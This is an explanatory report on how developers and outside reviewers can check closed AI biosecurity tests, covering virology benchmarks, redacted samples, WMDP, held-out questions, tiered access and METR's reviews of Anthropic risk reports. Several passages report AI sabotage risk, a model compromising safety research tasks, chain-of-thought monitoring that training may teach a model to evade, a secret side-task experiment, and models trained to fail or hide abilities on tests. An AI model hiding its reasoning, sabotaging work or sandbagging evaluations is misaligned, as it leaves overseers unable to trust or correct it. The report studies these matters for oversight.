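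Falsification conditions are especially useful for closed tests. Readers can't judge the questions, but the conditions let them see whether the developer set its criteria in advance and kept to them, without revealing any biology. Anthropic came closest to providing such conditions by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues also wanted to know how the results would combine. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra card raises the same question. The number of tests passed depends on how OpenAI counts refusals, so a reader would want to know how many passes it takes to change the rating.

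Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid such statements because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together. That is reasonable while the science is new, and the researchers ask only for an indicative list that developers can revise later. But without a list, a developer can see a high score and then decide that it doesn't count.

### One virology test, two formats

In its o3 report, OpenAI said the model scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its older model o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of problem.

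OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A single-answer version of the yeast question might list four possible causes, including the missing ethanol, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The harder version might ask the model to judge five statements about the cause, the check and the remedy, and random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

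When SecureBio ran both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. With 322 questions, chance would not usually produce a nine-point gap, even if the models had taken separate tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. Some of the difference could instead come from OpenAI's use of an early version of the test, which had slightly different questions.

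Readers could discover the discrepancy because SecureBio had its own copy of the questions and could run both models itself. They could also see why the two pairs of scores differed, because OpenAI had stated that it used the "single select multiple choice" format. Nobody had to publish any of the virology questions. If OpenAI had been the only organisation with the test, there would have been no second pair of scores to compare, even if it had reported the format just as honestly.

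SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored published advice. OpenAI did explain clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers. The virology result shows that a choice of format can easily hide an improvement, even when nobody intends to mislead.

Anthropic called the same test saturated in its Claude 4 report because the model had passed the experts' score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and a ceiling at that level would mean that more than half of the questions were faulty, which was implausible after SecureBio's extensive review. SecureBio later measured 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra, which supports Ho and Berg's view.

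The mismatch also affects the comparison between Gemini and human experts. The experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, but they took the harder virology format, while Gemini's score came from the easier one. Reed and colleagues say so in the caption to their chart, but Gemini's lead on that test is smaller than the chart suggests.

### Tests that are not benchmarks

Ho and Berg's June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI covered eight developers and every kind of biological evaluation, not only benchmarks. Their estimates of the share of benchmarks rest on few evaluations: four of ten were benchmarks at Anthropic, two of four at OpenAI and four of five at Google DeepMind.

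Ho and Berg found benchmarks the easiest evaluations to interpret because example questions were usually available, but Reed and colleagues found no examples in any report. The findings probably differ because Ho and Berg also read the papers that introduced the benchmarks, whereas STREAM counts only what is in the model report. A reader willing to look up the original paper can therefore understand a public benchmark fairly easily, but no such paper exists for a developer's private test.

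Most of the other evaluations were private, and the developers' descriptions were too short for Ho and Berg to tell what the evaluations measured. Their main example is Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which tested how well participants could plan to acquire a biological weapon. The group with only internet access scored 25%. Anthropic seemed to regard a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, but that would require an impossible score of 125%.

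That threshold would make sense if a participant could score more than 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores or the rubric. It also gave a second threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula. Ho and Berg guessed that Anthropic had divided the difference between the two groups by the score of the group with the model:

raw uplift = (score with model − score without model)/score with model

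For a fivefold improvement, this formula gives (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8, so their guess is probably right. But outsiders had to infer a definition that Anthropic could have given in one line, and knowing a rubric's maximum score would not help anyone make a weapon.

Anthropic drew this criticism partly because it had disclosed more than the other developers. Ho and Berg found no clear threshold for any individual test at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Outside reviews can penalize a developer for publishing a confusing result while sparing one that publishes nothing, unless they also count what is missing, as STREAM does.

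Private tests also make it hard to compare developers. Outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although Ho and Berg considered the two companies' models broadly similar in ability. Trends in disclosure also differed between the two companies. Anthropic's account of its biological tests grew from a few paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, while OpenAI's was substantially shorter for o3 than for its earlier reasoning models.

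### Readings of later reports

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 model report, and the first version of the standard still appears to be the latest. The lack of newer gradings is a serious gap in the evidence, because the reports that Reed and colleagues graded describe models that are now several generations old. They recommended repeating the grading for new releases, and had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

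Newer reviews are broader but examine biology less systematically. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers and includes newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that Anthropic prioritized biology in its tests of Sonnet 4.5, with no internal or external evaluation of chemical risk. A reader can find an omission like this in a report without seeing any test content.

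*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. All three companies had this problem.

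Simula credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than the other two companies, but found that it had stopped publishing some of those details. The details also matter for closed tests, because readers use public scores to check the private ones. Knowing how much of a public benchmark leaked into a model's training data helps them judge how far to trust the public scores.

The researchers also objected to how Anthropic presented its results. The card includes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula said Anthropic reported such declines in safety quietly under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows. STREAM would miss this problem because a checklist records whether information is present,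 not how prominent it is.

In early 2026 NIST invited comments on more general guidance, a draft of preliminary best practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft is meant mainly for the technical staff who run the tests, and secondarily for readers of evaluation reports.

### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is the more permissive version and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

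Outside reviewers published an assessment of the second half of that conclusion the same month. They agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but had four complaints about the evidence:

- The conclusion relied mostly on a small number of experts who judged the model's ideas and advice by hand. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three covered chemical weapons.
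- In one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the model may have had too few resources to show its full ability.
- Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for novel weapons since late May.
- Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outside parties a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks.

The small panels are a serious weakness. Suppose three in ten qualified chemists would think the model good enough to replace a specialist. A panel of three would include none of them about a third of the time, and every panelist would then reassure the developer. A panel of ten would include none of them about 3% of the time. The reviewers could raise this objection because the card gave them some idea of how many experts took part. Anthropic could disclose that number without revealing what any expert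 had asked the model.

On the RNA test, human participants had two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and up to two hours of tool use. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times more resources. A million tokens cost $50 at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1, and the reviewers put the pay of comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours of that pay comes to $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, so the estimate must allow for something else. The reviewers don't show their calculation.

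The reviewers' objection holds despite this uncertainty. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more computing power, and an attacker with a good reason to spend $500 would not stop at $50. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with the budget, or explain why the current budget is enough. A chart of scores against budget would settle much of the question without revealing any RNA sequences. If it showed that the score levelled off well before a million tokens, the objection would no longer hold.

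The reviewers could check Anthropic's published numbers and reasoning, but not the experts' judgements. They had no transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the model's ideas were as poor as the experts thought, or whether the experts had asked good questions. Their agreement with Anthropic therefore means that the published evidence supports the conclusion, assuming the experts were right. This is useful to know, since the evidence might not have supported it, but it is much weaker than an independent finding that the model lacks the ability.

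STREAM would have been little help with the most important evidence, because it doesn't cover expert red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on uplift studies, in an appendix based on interviews with people who have run them. They ask evaluators to explain how they chose the task and to say whether they consulted specialists. As developers rely more on expert judgement and less on benchmarks, the checklist will cover less of the evidence used to decide a model's risk level.

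The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of outside assessment. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations in-house and that input from external evaluators contributes to its decisions about serious risks. The card describes the outside tester METR's findings on automated AI research, but the reviewers found no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risk before release and published its GPT-5.5 report independently of the company.

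An outsider may have seen the evidence for Mythos 5.1 even though none was disclosed as having done so, and Anthropic could settle this by naming anyone who did. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the review.

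## Releasing samples, substitutes or tiers of the test

Without publishing the whole test, its owner can show outsiders more than the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 saw. The owner can publish a few questions with the dangerous words blacked out, release a safer test whose scores should rise and fall with those of the real one, or give the real test to a limited group of people.

### Redacted sample questions

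McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact major parts of an example question, as long as the rest still shows how complex the task is. For full credit, developers must also state in their report whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat.

Their model example, question BAM-23 from an invented test, asks for a detailed protocol for enhancing a trait of a pathogen. The word "redacted" replaces the trait and the pathogen, but the rest of the question is legible, including an instruction to assume access to a BSL-3 laboratory, a type built for work with dangerous airborne germs. Almost all of the answer is removed except its size, about 600 words of protocol in four steps and 450 words on containment. A closing note rates the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty and its level of technical detail as typical.

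A reader can tell from this that the test requires a long written plan and assumes an expensive laboratory. That would matter if the same report relied on the threat model in McCaslin and colleagues' other sample text, in which a small group has about $15,000 and at most undergraduate training. Such a group has no BSL-3 laboratory, so a high score would mostly show that the model can advise people who have one. A reader can raise this objection without knowing which pathogen the question is about.

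The reader can't judge the answer, however. The missing 600 words could be an excellent protocol, or nonsense that a lenient grader liked. How much a reader can check depends on where the editor cuts. The yeast question, for example, might look like this:

> A student purifies [REDACTED] with a commercial kit. The [REDACTED] should stick to a small filter while a wash solution rinses everything else away, then come off in water. She follows the printed steps, using a new bottle of wash solution, but ends up with almost no [REDACTED].

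The question still mentions the new bottle, so a reader could complain that it gives away the detail a novice would miss. An editor who removed the whole last sentence to be safe would also have hidden this flaw.

It is hard to check whether a sample question is representative, because the test's owner picks it. If the owner also publishes which models got each numbered question right, readers can check whether the sample is of middling difficulty. The owner could also number the questions and let a public lottery pick which one to publish. A safety review would still have to reject some draws, probably the most relevant ones, so the owner should report how many it rejected.

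Evaluators can also release a test's labels without its full text. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of whether manipulative prompts get models to reveal usable biomedical detail, gives each record identifiers for its subject, scenario, manipulation technique and wording variant. Its sanitised records keep these identifiers and the labels for the models' answers. Readers can therefore recompute the scores, and can group the variants of each scenario when calculating confidence intervals, since those variants aren't independent. But without the full answers, they can't check whether the grader labelled them correctly.

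### WMDP, a public substitute

A proxy benchmark replaces the dangerous test with a safer one that anyone can read. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where they argued that private tests were holding back research on reducing the risk. In one version of the paper, it has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop.

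The writers avoided the most dangerous facts and asked about knowledge that leads up to them, is closely related to them or is one component of them. Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the questions against US export controls.

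The team kept the 122 biology questions rejected in this process as a private set. If the public questions track dangerous knowledge, a model should do about equally well on both sets. Li and colleagues tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and found similar accuracy on the two sets. They then applied "unlearning", a kind of training that removes a model's knowledge of a subject. On the public biology questions, Zephyr fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on the private set fell to a similar level.

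The joint fall is better evidence than similar scores alone, which a model's general ability could produce. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, dropped by only 1.5 points, so the two biology sets must depend on some knowledge that most of the exam doesn't need. That knowledge may not be especially dangerous, though. The unlearning also removed much of the models' introductory virology, and a model that has lost it would fail both sets even if one were a poor proxy for the other. With only 122 questions, the margin of error on a score like Zephyr's is also about 8 points. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on newer models, because they don't have the private questions.

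The public set has become less informative over time. Lennart Justen, who helped write the benchmark, compared 27 models released up to April 2025 and found that several matched or beat experts on the biology part. Scores had levelled off well below 100%, which he took as a sign of saturation and of errors in the questions. The questions and answers have also been online since 2024, so a high score may partly reflect memory, though a low score is still informative if nobody trained the model to fail.

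Researchers now also use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares them on two small models, one from the Zephyr-7B family that Li and colleagues tested in 2024. Saturation matters much less here because the aim is to lower the score.

### Open construction, closed prompts

An owner can publish a full account of how it built a dangerous test instead of publishing a safer one. A project on bacterial weapons did this in three papers in December 2025. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers worked with ten biosecurity experts to divide a bacterial attack into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and the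 researchers kept 1,361.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from online writing sessions, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. It then removed duplicates and prompts that ordinary web searches could easily answer, which left 1,010. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) ran these on an open-source model and asked 15 experts to rate the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger.

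| Part of the test | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | All nine categories, with details of five | Details of the other four, which the researchers offer on request to people with a record of AI safety work |
| Tasks | Number in each category; a few examples | The ordered list of 117, which only vetted users may see |
| Prompts | How the researchers wrote and chose them; sample questions | The 1,010 prompts |
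| Grading | Rating scales; thresholds; average scores | Individual ratings |
| Model tested | That it is open-source and refused about 8% of prompts | Its name |

The researchers withheld the task list because the tasks, in order, could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and they withheld the model's name because the model rarely refused requests. Both reasons are sensible, but without the name, even someone who obtained the prompts could not repeat the experiment. The third paper also doesn't explain how to get the prompts.

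The published numbers are detailed enough for readers to find an inconsistency. One measure counts an answer as risky if experts rated it dangerous, or rated it both accurate and complete. At the stricter of two thresholds, 47.6% of all answers were risky on this measure. A later table splits the same measure into the nine categories, and every category is between 75.9% and 94.4%. An overall percentage can't be lower than all of its parts, so either the two tables use different definitions or one of them is wrong. The model's overall grade of B+ averages a C on this measure with two As. With the category figures, the C would be an F and the average would be about a B−.

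The paper's figures for the riskiest answers also disagree. It reports that 124 prompts exceeded a threshold and that 10.1% of the 942 rated answers exceeded the same threshold, but 10.1% of 942 is about 95. Anyone can find both discrepancies without seeing a prompt, though neither shows that the model is dangerous.

Readers can't check the ratings. When the researchers discarded scores more than a quarter of the scale from the median, the results barely changed. They published no kappa or similar measure of agreement, so readers don't know how often the experts disagreed.

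The test has no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this reduces the hazard and stops developers from training on the answers. A leaked copy would contain no expert advice, but a developer could still train a model to refuse these exact prompts, and anyone repeating the test has to recruit another panel of experts.

### Sharing the whole test with selected organisations

SecureBio gives the Virology Capabilities Test free to any organisation with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. Developers, universities, research groups and government agencies can request it. A recipient can read the questions, look for wrong answers and run the test on any model it can access, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's o3.

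Readers need a track record, not an invitation from the developer whose model is being tested, so some will be people the developer would not have picked. But the technician who knows about bad batches of yeast enzyme would probably not qualify on her own.

The recipients also include the developers whose models the test measures, and SecureBio has limited means of checking whether one of them has trained on the questions. Sharing can also make scores harder to compare, because different groups run different versions. The original test had 322 questions, and the July 2026 release has 279. Beam's developer ran only the 107 that need no images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. That result is also not comparable with Astra's 55.78% on the original 322 questions, although both are reported under the same test name.

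Beam's developer describes the virology test as excluding explicitly hazardous material. If that is right, contamination must be a large part of the reason for restricting it. Contamination is sometimes the only stated reason for restricting a test. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark that includes tests of AI agents working with databases of virus sequences. The researchers published the code but withheld the full dataset to keep it out of training data, and they invite other researchers to write to them for access. A test may therefore be available only on request because it is dangerous or just because its owner wants it to stay useful, and owners should state which.

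### Held-out questions and score gaps

The owner of a test can share only some of the questions and compare a model's scores on the shared and held-out parts. Suppose an evaluator has 180 virology questions, gives a random 120 to developers and holds out the other 60. A new model gets 90 of the 120 shared questions right (75%) and 36 of the 60 held-out questions right (60%). The 15-point gap suggests that some shared questions got into the model's training data.

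The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25/120 + 0.6 × 0.4/60) = 7.5 percentage points

The 95% interval is therefore about 15 points either way, so chance could almost explain the gap. With only 20 held-out questions, the interval would be 23 points either way and the same gap would be very weak evidence of a leak, so small held-out sets can reveal only severe leaks.

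The shared questions might also be easier by accident. If virologists who have seen neither part of the test score 5 points higher on the shared questions, only 10 points of the model's gap still need an explanation.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, describe a gap of this kind in GSM8k, an arithmetic benchmark. Other researchers had written a new set of similar school problems, and some Phi and Mistral models did up to 13% worse on it. The GSM8k questions were public, so the new set served as the held-out part.

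On a dangerous capability test, a model can also score lower on the shared questions than on the secret ones, if its developer has trained it to fail or refuse the shared questions. An evaluator should therefore look for suspiciously low shared scores as well as high ones.

A small gap between scores on released and held-out questions doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in guidance on ISED's website, points out that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones and train on those. Such training could also raise the held-out score, which would shrink the gap. The institute concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions reduces the risk much, though evaluators still disagree about how large it should be. It suggests that impartial third parties, including government institutes, should keep the withheld questions.

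Each use also exposes the held-out questions a little. When an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them. The evaluator therefore has to trust the developer's promise not to record them, replace the questions regularly, or run the model somewhere else.

### Sealed exams

Cruz and Aji propose that AI researchers copy the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems secret until the contest and publish them afterwards. The exam would work as follows:

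1. Contributors submit tasks, and a small committee selects and seals them.
2. The organisers publish a hash, a short code computed from the sealed file that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. Developers commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone sees the tasks.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software and settings.
5. After scoring, the organisers release the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

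Committing in advance also stops a developer from trying many versions and reporting the best. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which found that one developer tried up to 27 private variants before releasing a model. Cruz and Aji have not yet run an exam.

The method handles contamination well because the questions are published only after the models have taken the exam. Any technician can then object to a rubric. But every exam needs new questions, which are expensive when virologists write them. Assurance is also weaker when developers keep their models on their own servers, as Cruz and Aji admit, because the organisers can't see what is running there.

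The method doesn't suit dangerous content, because the answers are as useful to an attacker after the test as before it. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of tasks that could reveal security weaknesses, or redacting parts of them. A delay helps when a software flaw can be fixed in the meantime, which isn't possible with a biological virus.

A developer could still have the people who wrote its closed virus test write a sealed exam of harmless troubleshooting questions under the same rules. Publishing that exam after it is run would show outsiders how well the writers choose problems and write rubrics, but not whether they made a mistake in the virus questions.

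### Access by tier

An owner can also sort the information about a test by who may see it. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a three-tier scheme based on discussions among its member companies and other experts. Some entries in the scheme depend on the results, so a worrying result may move them to a more private tier.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usually in this tier | In this tier, depending on the results |
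|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; who took part; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | In-depth methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; how testers enhanced the model |
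| Private | The developer, the evaluator and the government bodies that need the information for a decision | Private datasets; data used to train a model for a biology benchmark | Specific weaknesses of a model |

The questions and answer keys of a closed test fall in the private tier, so a trusted outside researcher would learn a lot about how the evaluator ran the test but would not normally see the test itself. However, the Forum accepts in a footnote that sharing a proprietary dataset with trusted networks may sometimes be worthwhile.

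Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation instead. That number would help readers interpret a low score, which is much more reassuring after 2,000 hours than after 20, and an attacker couldn't use it.

One weakness is that eight of the 18 kinds of information, including the name of the model, can move between tiers depending on the results, so the public may get the most detail about tests that went well. A sudden omission can also be revealing. If a developer names the model in ten reports and leaves it out of the next, readers, including attackers, will guess why.

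The Forum also doesn't specify who decides whether a researcher is trusted. Presumably the owner of the information does, so a developer's critics would depend on that developer for access. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already give many details of their evaluations to outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

The Canadian institute's "selective disclosure" starts from the opposite default to the Forum's, since the evaluator publishes whatever it has no good reason to hold back. The guidance distinguishes three audiences:

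- The public gets enough to understand the results without help for misuse.
- Trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies, get more sensitive information under controls.
- The developer gets detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that it can fix them.

The guidance treats developers separately because it covers outside evaluators as well as companies that test their own models. A weapons dataset may go to a few carefully vetted recipients with a legitimate need to know. But a developer that receives too much could use it to game the next test. Sharing detailed findings without the answer key can still help a developer fix a model, and is consistent with the institute's advice to leave held-out questions with a third party.

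### Two precedents from biology

Biologists have already had to decide who may read dangerous details in a scientific paper. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

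The board had no power to enforce this. The journals would consider it if the government arranged for scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details. No such arrangement existed, and building one across several countries' laws proved difficult. In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that redaction was not workable for these papers and favoured publishing them in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

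The redaction therefore delayed publication by some months and brought the result a great deal of publicity. People still dispute whether the board was right to change its mind. But its original plan would have failed even if everyone had agreed about the hazard, because it depended on a system of restricted access that did not exist.

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and several other organisations on the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that some screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. Afterwards the software caught, on average, about 97% of the variants predicted to be most likely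 to work. The researchers did not make the proteins to check those predictions.

The paper openly describes the findings and the fix, but withholds the most sensitive data and code. Scientists who want these must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, stating who they are and how they intend to use the material. The material is tiered by hazard, and Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the system running. *Science* accepted this arrangement as a condition of the paper's publication, so the restriction and the means of access were introduced together.

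That case was easier in some respects because the companies that most needed the details had worked on the repair and already had them. In 2012, flu laboratories around the world could claim to need the missing data. The restriction also gives only partial protection, since anyone who can use the design tools could generate new variants without applying to anyone.

For a closed AI test, the most useful feature is that IBBIS, not Microsoft, decides who gets access. A developer could give its questions and answer key to a similar body, and a critic the developer disliked could apply to read them. Unlike users of a scientific dataset, successful applicants would also have to keep the questions away from anyone who trains models.

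## Independent reviewers who see the withheld material

A developer can also show its closed test to a reviewer who reads everything and then reports publicly on it. Under the STREAM standard, a sensitive detail that a developer leaves out of its model report still counts as reported if an independent party has seen it and attests to it.

Suppose the owner of the closed 40-question virus test shows it to a virologist at another institution. If she attests only that she has read the test and thinks it sound, readers learn little more than that the test exists. Without revealing any virology, she could instead report that she disputes the answer key on two questions, and that the new model's score of 24 could be anywhere from 22 to 26 depending on how those two are resolved. The threshold is 20, so the dispute doesn't change the conclusion. She could also say that she had no time to read the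 model's answers.

Readers would also want to know who chose the reviewer, what she saw, who could cut material from her report, and whether she could have published an unfavourable one. The answers vary a great deal.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The fullest public record of such reviews comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of a particular kind of catastrophe. The reviews cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, and the automation of AI research.

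| Published | Subject | What the public could not see | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Short technical passages, each marked | Checked it for confidential information; changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages, each marked | Could redact or veto; one minor point reworded |
| May 2026 | Research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 | The staff survey and other evidence behind the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
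| November 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Could redact anything |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of Anthropic's reports, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the full draft in August, along with the planned redactions, an internal review and samples of test data, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

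METR also listed the assumptions its assessment would rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because a company that gave false answers would risk having its own staff contradict it.

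METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic monitors that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. However, METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more training had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

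Those estimates were also among the few redactions that METR considered material to its assessment of Anthropic's claims. METR thought Anthropic was right to remove them, but persuaded the company to tell readers that they existed. Readers therefore learned which redactions mattered, although the American redaction laws don't require anyone to tell them.

The review also changed Anthropic's report before the public saw it. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. These fixes improved the report but hid some of what had been wrong with it. METR has since addressed this by publishing two reviews, one of the report as METR first received it and one of the planned revision, with a list of the differences.

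In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes several facts METR learned only from private correspondence. An automated scan of Anthropic's training environments for harmful incentives had failed to run on 4% of them, though a basic human check suggested those were no worse than the rest. An experiment on whether the model could carry out a secret side task had methodological problems, and the model probably did worse on it than Anthropic had reported. This was reassuring about the model, but METR also concluded that other experiments in the report were more likely to contain mistakes nobody had caught.

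### The missing survey answer

The May 2026 review is the clearest case of a reviewer finding a fault that no outsider could have found. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at one in a thousand would have ticked the same box. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people write in any percentage.

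Five of the 16 at first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The company disclosed to METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

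METR also complained that the survey's title named the safety threshold at stake and that a heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. It also objected that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

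METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had its own test results and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR thus distinguished whether the model was safe enough from whether Anthropic had shown it, two judgements that model reports tend to combine. A biology reviewer could usefully do the same. If fewer than ten experts judged Claude Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons, as its outside reviewers estimated, counting one missing answer as "no" would matter even more than it did in a survey of 16.

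The survey questions and replies were never part of the report, so it contained no marked redactions for METR to assess, and a duty to explain redactions would not have helped readers in this case. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the questions and replies.

### The November 2026 investigation

METR's latest and deepest investigation shows how much a reviewer can learn but not pass on. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic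 had not yet released.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. METR saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and Anthropic's own analyses, and interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Anthropic had given access on the condition that it could redact anything in METR's report, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could respond only by stating publicly how much access it had received, that Anthropic had redacted the report, and whether its findings depended on the missing parts, which they did.

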